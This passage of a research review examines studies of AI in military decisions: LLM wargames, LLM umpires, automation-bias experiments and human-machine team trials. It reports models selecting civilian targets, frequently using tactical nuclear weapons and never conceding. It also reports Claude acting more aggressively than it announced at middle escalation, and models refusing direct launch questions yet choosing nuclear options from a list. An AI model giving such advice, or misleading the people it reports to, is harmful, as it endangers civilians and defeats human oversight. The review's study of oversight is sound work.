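Later studies measured narrower outcomes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. He measured how often each model struck civilian targets, how often it struck dual-use targets (such as a power station that serves both a city and a base), and the average and maximum civilian harm of the strikes it selected. He adapted the harm scores from a figure that armed forces use in planning.

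All three models selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of supplier could matter a good deal. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that an armed force would have missed if it had tested only a model's first recommendation.

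These numbers describe off-the-shelf models with no lawyer or commander to stop them. Drinkall does not claim that the numbers predict how a system adapted for military use would behave, or that each crisis has one correct decision. The measures would still be useful in a test with people, because if a model proposes three or four strikes on civilian targets in each simulation, researchers can count how many an officer catches.

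In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied nuclear escalation. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own intended action and privately chose its real one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Newer models have since replaced these three too.

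Each model took a side 14 times, counting games against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

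GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Testing the model only without time pressure could therefore have misled a government into buying it for its caution. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

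Two other findings are relevant to how a person could supervise such an adviser. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Someone who had learned to trust its announcements at low levels would have been misled as the conflict escalated. However, Claude was misleading an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, which is different from deceiving its own commander. The second finding is that a written caveat may reassure a reader without making the recommendation safer. In one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike anyway.

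The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 per player in each turn. An adviser's superior would need about five minutes to read one player's reasoning for a single turn, but the commander in the Australian example had ninety seconds.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that models do not have the role these studies give them. American law calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. The objection is a good reply to headlines about machines starting wars, but a president who must approve every launch may still ask a model for options. None of these games includes that president, so they show what she might read but not whether she would believe it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, make a similar point about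 the US Army's trials of generative AI in planning, describing the effect on human judgement as unexplored.

### The model, the prompt or the rules

League and Dawson, the Livermore analysts, expected escalation when they set up their own game with AI players in 2026. Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, were in a military crisis. The players set their own aims and could write any move they liked. They demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

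They compare this result with Payne's, whose players had set goals and a menu of moves. Put side by side, the two studies leave one combination untried:

| | Players set their own aims | The game sets an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson, first two set-ups: no war | League and Dawson, third set-up: nuclear use |
| Menu of moves | Not tried in either study | Payne: frequent tactical nuclear use |

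The table suggests that the aim matters more than the menu of actions. But the evidence is thin, because League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and the two studies also used different scenarios. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Researchers have proposed at least three causes. Payne points to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in War on the Rocks, point to the training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the rules of the game, and some evidence from outside wargaming supports them. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested seven models in a simple three-agent game, changed one rule at a time and found that the rule about who bears the losses affected the models' behaviour.

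The wording of the prompt may also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tests the effect of the prompt's language. The first nine rounds of a crisis over a fictional resource called "oranium" are fixed in advance, and the model advises only on the tenth, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Because the history is always the same, any systematic difference must come from the language of the prompt. In the same study, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly chose nuclear options from Payne's menu. A model's refusal to answer a direct question is therefore weak evidence of what it will recommend when the same act is one option on a list.

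To separate the causes, League and Dawson propose keeping one version of one model and one scenario while varying the type of move and the source of the aims. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. By the formula used for the Stanford game, 400 runs, with 100 for each combination, would be enough to detect a gap of about 14 points for either factor. Showing that a menu makes a set aim more dangerous would require the aim's effect to differ by about 28 points between runs with and without a menu, compared with 81 points in the Stanford game.

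Running the same model more times does not remove its bias because, as League and Dawson argue, the bias skews every run in the same way. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the simulated world, apparently because the models were reproducing history. The remedy is to compare different models and to check them against an outside benchmark, such as human play or a mathematically optimal strategy.

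If the aims are the main cause, League and Dawson say, earlier studies measured the experimental setup rather than the models. That would be only partly reassuring, because a real headquarters also supplies an aim and often a list of options. "Resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary aim for a government. Armed forces would then have to control who writes the aims as carefully as who approves the strike.

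Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. They still consider Payne's study thoughtful and say much of the commentary reads too much into it. League and Dawson reply that wargames should study whoever makes the decisions, including teams of people and machines. A mixed team would be the most informative player for research on oversight, but the studies by Rivera, Drinkall and Payne include no such teams.

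### A language model as umpire

A language model is attractive as an umpire when players can write any move they like, because fixed tables of outcomes soon fail to cover what they write. Suppose a player writes, "The operator checks the drone video before she approves the strike." The model must then determine whether she has time, whether the video shows the children behind the truck, and whether the launcher escapes while she looks.

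In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how much such rulings vary, using 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script, so their actions did not depend on the umpire. An action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die reached a target number, so a roll of 12 would succeed against a target of 11 but fail against a target of 13. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only what set the target: a rulebook, a model that could adjust the rulebook's number, a model that chose its own number, or a panel of four models.

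He then had each model judge the same actions again. A model that started from the rulebook's number changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes, or roughly 11 to 23 actions. When it could judge freely, it changed 14 to 16 per cent, or 53 to 60 actions. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about three percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. The umpire's freedom therefore mattered more than which of these two models did the judging.

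These changes may not show in the totals. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A single reversal can change the course of events if it concerns the veto that would have stopped a strike. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every repeat run.

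Epstein measured consistency, not correctness. A rulebook that always lets the operator notice the error would be perfectly consistent but wrong. He cites the wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards the umpire as the "dominant player" because the umpire controls the reality everyone else sees. Epstein's remedies, which come from wargaming practice, are to record the reason for every ruling, rotate umpires, use panels, and let outsiders review the record.

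### Five ways for a model-run game to fail

Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, name five failure modes of open-ended wargames that use language models. In a game about the strike on the rocket launcher, four of them might look like this:

- Adjudication opacity: the umpire rules that the operator noticed the school bus in time, and nobody can find out why.
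- Role collapse: the model that plays the legal adviser starts to argue like the commander, and the legal check disappears.
- Escalation through adjudication: neither side attacks a city, but the umpire describes a stray missile landing in one, and both sides respond to that.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no player thinks of disguising a truckload of drainpipes as a launcher, although a human enemy might do so on the first day.

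The fifth, decision laundering, is the most damaging to oversight. Someone builds a choice into the game, and the result is then presented as a finding. Suppose a general wants to drop human approval for strikes on launchers. His staff write a scenario in which launchers move every two minutes, tell the model to minimise losses and run it a thousand times. Automatic fire wins 83 per cent of the games, and the general tells a parliamentary committee that the simulation recommended it. The committee can question him, but he may not know why the model ruled as it did, and the staff officer who chose the two-minute interval has moved to another post.

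This is a failure of accountability even if every ruling in the game was reasonable. The large number of runs makes it worse, since a thousand games sound more authoritative than one general's opinion. *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, a set of slides for professional wargamers, says never to give AI a decision that requires legal or moral accountability, because AI cannot take responsibility. Decision laundering can get round this rule because the general still formally makes the decision.

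### Speed and the demand for a safety case

Riedl and Matlin argue that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They do not consider ordinary benchmark scores sufficient evidence. For now, they would use open-ended games to stress-test models that influence decisions. Such a game can reveal that a model gives dangerous advice, but passing it does not show that the model is safe.

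The case for adopting language models faster rests on the flaws of human wargames. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that human games are expensive and opaque. Cheaper games would let academics and ordinary citizens test ideas that now stay within a small circle, though if they all use the same model, the games will vary less than the people playing them. League and Dawson expect hundreds of games in hours instead of dozens over months, with a fuller record of the reasoning. They want to judge AI players against human players, not perfection. Nobody demands a safety case for human players, whose game may have been run only once and without a comparison group.

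That comparison is reasonable, but forty-eight teams of officials make different mistakes, and an organiser can ask each team why, whereas one model can make the same mistake in every run and in every headquarters that uses it. The model's developer may also update it halfway through a study. League and Dawson suggest storing models locally to prevent this, although researchers would then lose access to some of the most advanced versions, which may be the ones commanders use.

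In a more modest test, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played a whole wargame alone and produced a coherent story, but there were critical failures of procedure. In the second, AI helped people with the rules and the umpiring. It taught the game well but carried it out inaccurately. In the third, the organisers repeated the cooperative game with the rules in a structured format, and both compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly.

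The trial fits Epstein's finding that a model umpires more consistently when it starts from a rulebook. But it is only one event, the centre gives no error rates, and the participants may have improved between the second and third phases simply because they had played before. The more important warning from the trial is in the first phase: a coherent story with broken rules is hard to catch, because readers check a story for sense before they check it for procedure. In a game about oversight, for example, the report could read well even if it had the operator veto a strike two turns after jamming had cut her link.

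The purpose of a game should determine how strict its safety case is. A designer who uses a model to explain rules or find holes in a scenario needs little more than a person to check the output. A ministry that wants to set rules of engagement based on simulated games should have to show much more: the exact model and instructions, how often a second run reversed the umpire's rulings, how many rulings each conclusion depends on, and whether a different model gave the same result. It should also have to show that human players behave the same way, which would again require recruiting officials to play.

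## Experiments on how individuals use machine advice

The language models in Drinkall's simulated crises proposed strikes on civilian targets, but the simulations included no officer who could reject them. To measure how often people would catch such mistakes, researchers give individuals a short identification task, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong, and record how they use it. The task takes minutes, so a study can recruit hundreds or thousands of people and avoid the small samples that weaken most wargames.

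### One trial of the aircraft task

In the main military version of this experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They started with five practice pictures, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real trials, five easier and five harder.

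In an easier trial, a participant might see a partly obscured aircraft for ten seconds and answer "enemy". She then reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as friendly, and that the algorithm "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions. Her first answer is shown again, and she gives a final one, either staying with "enemy" or switching to "friendly". In a harder trial, she may have only seven seconds, and one of the three features is completely hidden, so she may be unable to check the advice against the picture.

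The experimenters vary three things at random:

- whether the adviser is an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser has finished extensive testing and training or is still going through it
- whether the advice is right or wrong

This gives eight conditions. In the ninth, the participant reads that her team could not reach her, and her first answer stands.

The human analyst is there for comparison. If people follow bad advice from a human as readily as from an AI, the problem is with advice in general, and a safeguard aimed only at AI would miss part of it.

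In a later study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sorted responses to the algorithm into four outcomes:

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

These labels are cruder than the definitions they are based on, because automation bias is a pattern across many decisions. Someone who follows one wrong recommendation from a system that is usually right has made an error but may not be biased.

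### Nine thousand adults in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials in which they received advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst who had finished testing. When the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human.

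The main finding was that the predicted chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice rose and then fell with people's background in AI, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their view, novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

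The curve alone does not support the last part. People with the most background switched at a rate of 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for novices, so if the novices' rate is a sign of aversion, the lower rate looks like a stronger one. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on the more important question of whether the switches were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

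Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. This makes it hard to say how much they should have relied on the advice. When two people disagree on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent, it is best to go with whoever is right more often. Someone who is guessing should therefore accept advice from almost anyone. The advice in the experiment was right about half the time, so it contradicted participants in about half the trials. They switched in 23 per cent of trials, or a little under half of the disagreements. That is a fairly low rate for people who could barely tell the aircraft apart and had often just read that their adviser was extensively tested.

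Horowitz and Kahn found a large difference between future officers and the general public. They had defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect the people who do this job in real operations to be any different.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

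The paper contains several rates that are easy to confuse because they are shares of different things:

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched their answer | 14% | 23% | All trials with advice |
| Switched their answer, in the comparison of conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not stated |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% | Apparently all easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
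| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm, adjusted for differences between people | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |

Cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public in both pairs of switching rates, although the rates in one pair are about twice those in the other. The third row covers 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about how many easier trials with AI advice of either kind the design should have produced. The last row is the most useful for human oversight because it shows how often people went wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. The public did this about twice as often as the cadets.

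The cadets also switched more often when their adviser had finished testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. These percentages use the same unstated base as those in the second row. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no statistically significant difference to either group, so on this evidence neither had a clear bias towards machines as such.

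Kahn and colleagues link the cadets' response to "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. However, the adviser labelled "extensively tested" was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets responded sensibly to the labels but gained nothing from them. In an armed force, the assurance that a system is well tested comes from its developer or the office that bought it, and relying on that assurance protects an officer only if the testing was good.

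### Why the aversion rate is misleading

The published rates of algorithm aversion are almost identical, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They also conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

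The counts do not seem to support this. The algorithm should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. But if the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent), they would have been wrong in only about 59 of those 258 trials. The 229 cases must then include many in which a cadet was right from the start, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept her answer, which is not aversion in any ordinary sense.

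Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own first answers. A better measure would use only trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the algorithm was right. The researchers could calculate this from their existing data, and it might show that cadets and the public differ after all.

### Whether training explains the gap

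Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The paper says it cannot prove that training was the cause.

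The most obvious alternative is skill. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the public 52 per cent. This affects the comparison in a way that is easy to miss, because a person who starts out right more often meets misleading advice more often. Suppose a cadet and a member of the public each complete 200 trials, and the adviser is right in 100 of them:

| | Cadet | Member of the public |
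|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | 77 | 52 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 23 | 48 |
| All disagreements | 100 | 100 |

The cadet and the member of the public each disagree with the adviser 100 times. If each gives way in 30 per cent of disagreements, the advice misleads the cadet 23 times and corrects her 7 times, while it misleads the member of the public 16 times and corrects him 14 times. The cadet would appear to have more automation bias, although both treat advice the same way.

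In the actual results, the cadets did better despite this handicap. If accuracy in the easier trials matched practice scores, the cadets gave up a correct answer in about 11 per cent of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it (8.3 out of 77), and the public did so in about 35 per cent (18.2 out of 52). The public's rate is therefore more than three times the cadets', a wider gap than in the published rates.

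But the cadets' skill also gave them a good reason to keep their own answers, whether or not the adviser was an AI. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time should switch only for an adviser who is right more often. The cadets had just seen their practice results, so they had some idea of how accurate they were.

The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their statistical model. But those scores were based on only five pictures, so they measure skill poorly. If the pictures were equally hard and all the cadets equally able, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 23. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill. In the same model, a person's background in AI had no detectable effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that the cadets' knowledge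 of AI protected them. However, a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study could have gone undetected.

Effort may matter too. A score of 52 per cent, with nothing hidden and no time limit, suggests that some members of the public did not understand the task or were not really trying. Someone who clicks at random will be right at first in half the trials with wrong advice, and will then switch to the wrong answer in half of those. The researchers would therefore record automation bias in 25 per cent of these trials, more than the public's 18.2 per cent. They could check for this by counting how often people switched after the adviser had agreed with them, since attentive participants have little reason to do that.

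The groups also differed in when they took part. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much, but they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater background in AI. The course director emailed 529 cadets, of whom 44.6 per cent volunteered and completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The public sample came from nine countries, and the model adjusted for age and sex but not for country.

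West Point could test the effect of training directly by giving a randomly chosen half of a class its lessons on AI before the aircraft task and the other half the same lessons afterwards. Selection, motivation and test date would then be the same for both halves.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Deciding whether to kill someone may feel quite different from labelling an aircraft. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes more vivid by showing participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants then carried out a simulated mission in which an armed drone visited 12 places.

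At each location, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Each photograph had a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate her confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, after which she answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot said that it could process such images but might be mistaken. In fact it analysed nothing and disagreed with the participant in half the trials, regardless of who was right. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of these disagreements, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, 423 American adults taking part online reversed theirs in 67.3 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Accuracy across the whole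 mission fell only about half as much, because the robot agreed with participants in the other trials and they then nearly always kept their answer.

These reversal rates are shares of disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the 23 per cent in the aircraft task, which is a share of all trials with advice. As shares of disagreements, the rates are roughly 28 per cent for the cadets, 46 per cent for the young public, and 58 and 67 per cent for the two groups with the robot. The remaining gap may arise because participants in the easier aircraft trials could check the advice against the aircraft features they had seen, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second.

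The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. People changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a version that gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for the animated humanoid. Making a targeting system look less human would therefore probably do little to stop people from deferring to it.

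Participants were more likely to defer to the robot if they were unsure of their first answer or thought the robot was intelligent, and less likely if they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to resist bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold fire.

The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people defer to AI more than they would to a confident colleague. It also did not sample military personnel. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend testing soldiers and police officers in more realistic settings.

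### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey on trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war, and rated their trust in it from one to five. The survey was a conjoint experiment, meaning that it randomly varied features of the descriptions, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation, to estimate the effect of each on trust.

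On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, a difference of about a third of a step on the original five-point scale. Civilian deaths had a larger effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation.

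Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. He also reports that, like his own study, Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) found little support for handing decisions over to machines completely.

Lushenko argues that his results contradict scholars who think military personnel defer uncritically to machines. But a survey can show only that officers disapprove of uncritical deference. An officer might sincerely write that AI should never have the final say and still approve forty recommendations in a row at the end of a night shift. Lushenko himself warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve technologies they do not trust.

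The West Point study measured both stated trust in AI and behaviour. Average trust was almost the same for the cadets (0.61) and the public (0.59), but wrong advice misled the public about twice as often, a difference that a survey of trust alone would not have shown.

The public and the cadets differed on individual questions. Among the public, people who thought AI was generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the public and more worried that it was dangerous, a combination that a single trust score can hide.

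Stated trust sometimes predicts reliance. In the nine-country study, people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to change their answers in response to an algorithm's advice. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a civilian experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which AI advice seemed more likely to mislead participants who thought well of AI. But in the model that compared cadets with the public, attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. The link is too unreliable for surveys of trust to replace tests of behaviour.

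### What a short task leaves out

Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks choose an answer before they see any advice. This resembles a safeguard that Holbrook and colleagues suggest, a period of deliberation before the advice appears. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. An officer who opens a list of targets that software has already ranked gets the advice first, so she may be easier to mislead than the participants were.

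The aircraft task also covers only mistakes people make by following advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that it cannot detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, an officer may not look for a school near a target if the software hasn't marked one.

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, which is too short for fatigue or habit to develop. *From reliability to fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that attention may wane when people only monitor displays. It also cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. An adviser that is wrong half the time cannot create this problem. Studying it would require a system that is right, for example, 99 per cent of the time, but then only about one participant in ten would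 see an error in a ten-trial session. Researchers would need much longer sessions, which would also be closer to real military work. Kahn and colleagues note that decision-support software has helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period in its war against Iran.

The experiments also leave out rank. A lieutenant may find it much harder to reject a recommendation if a colonel has already praised the system or is waiting for the strike. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias, but the fault would lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and retraining the lieutenant would not fix the problem.

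Finally, these experiments involved no real casualties, and no participant had to explain a decision to a commander, a court or a family. Real responsibility might make people check more carefully, or it might make them follow the machine because an officer who overrules a correct warning is easier to blame than one who accepts a wrong recommendation. Stress can also lead people to reject a machine's advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification in 1988 before shooting down an Iranian airliner.

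## Simulator and field trials of human–machine teams

The aircraft task paired one person with one adviser for a few minutes. In a real operation, as in UNIDIR's iceberg model, several people share control over a weapon, so testing only the operator won't reveal a planner's mistake. Some researchers therefore test whole teams of people and machines in simulators or field exercises.

### Control in advance and in real time

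TNO, the Dutch research organisation, has proposed a way to design and evaluate human–machine teams. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) hold that people must make all moral decisions. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, such as firing a missile or flying a camera drone low over people's homes.

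A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, as when a crew launches a guided torpedo at a ship. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound is harder to classify, and so is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary and that experts have to judge each case. Two experts watching the same trial could therefore disagree about whether the machine had made a moral decision.

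People can exercise control before or during a mission. With prior control, an officer tells the camera drone before take-off never to fly low over civilians. With real-time control, an operator watches the video and sends the drone higher when civilians appear. The operator may have only seconds to react, whereas the officer has time to think but doesn't know who will be there. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute changes. A trial that begins at take-off would therefore miss much of the control they recommend.

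### Three measures and how they can mislead

TNO proposes that laboratory trials measure whether people felt in control, whether they were able to make the moral decisions, and whether the team's conduct matched their values.

Researchers use questionnaires and interviews to measure how much control people feel they have. An earlier TNO experiment shows why the answers should be interpreted with care. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked experienced ambulance nurses to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic. Each nurse worked with a software agent to send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, with too few resources to follow the medical guidelines for everyone. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work, which gave the software different amounts of autonomy, and in one of them the software only gave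 advice.

The nurses felt in control when they soon saw the consequences of the team's decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. The consequences of prior control usually come later, so an officer whose instructions determine everything a drone does may feel she has little control over it. An operator whose screen changes whenever he clicks may feel he has a lot of control, even if the clicks don't affect the drone.

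The software also displayed explanations of its reasoning, such as its confidence level. The nurses made little use of them during the task but called them useful afterwards. An evaluator relying only on interviews would have concluded that the explanations helped.

*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone task that could help distinguish feeling responsible from having control. Participants watch ten 40-second videos of drone flights. A sound signals that the software is handing over control, and ten seconds later the video stops and six actions appear, some greyed out. Participants have up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the last trial, every action leads to a crash, and participants then fill in a questionnaire about moral responsibility. If participants blame themselves for this crash, their sense of responsibility is poor evidence that they had any control.

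TNO's second measure, moral ability, covers whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. Researchers can time each decision, or pause the simulation and ask the decision-maker where the civilians are. For a planner, they would check how well she predicted the situation the team later faced. A high score means the person was able to judge well, but she may still have judged badly.

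For the third measure, researchers ask team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. By then the members know the outcome, and they will probably judge a risky house search that saved a child more favourably than an identical one that found nobody. Soldiers may also approve of conduct that the residents of the house would object to. TNO's 2021 measures included a useful check on these judgements, comparing the team's behaviour with written rules such as rules of engagement. The 2023 list replaces that check with moral ability, but a trial could easily use both.

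A team could do well on felt control and values just because the software happened to make no mistakes in a session. Its members would probably feel in control and approve of the results, even if they would have missed every mistake. To test whether people would catch mistakes, researchers have to make the software fail.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

TNO tried out part of its approach in a search-and-rescue scenario for the Dutch defence ministry. The researchers imagined a robot dog like Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities such a robot might have in about eight years. It carries cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons. In the scenario, an explosion has hit a block of flats in the fictional country of Maresland, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible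 attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill. The researchers wanted to examine five situations: the robot in sight, out of sight, searching a house, helping to sort the injured by urgency, and cut off from the network.

Several soldiers said control was important, but they did not want to approve many of the robot's actions, because this would add to their workload. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest more prior control as one way to reduce the requests for approval. The soldiers also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some had trouble telling whether a robot in front of them was hostile.

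A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on values, where they discussed conflicts such as that between their own safety and the residents' safety. One said that if they had wanted to avoid all risk to their troops, they "might better have stayed at home". They also found practical problems that a designer might have overlooked. The robot's cameras are about 70 centimetres off the ground, so it could miss a victim whom a standing person would see. It can't handcuff anyone, and an enemy who spots it will know that soldiers are close by.

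This worked well as an early design exercise, but as a test of oversight it covered little beyond the soldiers' sense of control. The soldiers named their values but did not score the team's conduct against them, and their situational awareness came up only in their own comments. The researchers did not compare different team designs or count how many robot errors the soldiers caught.

TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a laboratory test that can measure the degree of human control, but objective measures are still at an early stage. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports on a focus group of five experts, held because designers of such teams lacked suitable metrics. The discussion pointed to situation awareness and task performance as objective measures of one part of control, namely whether people can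 trace the system's actions back to a human decision.

### A simulation that never ran

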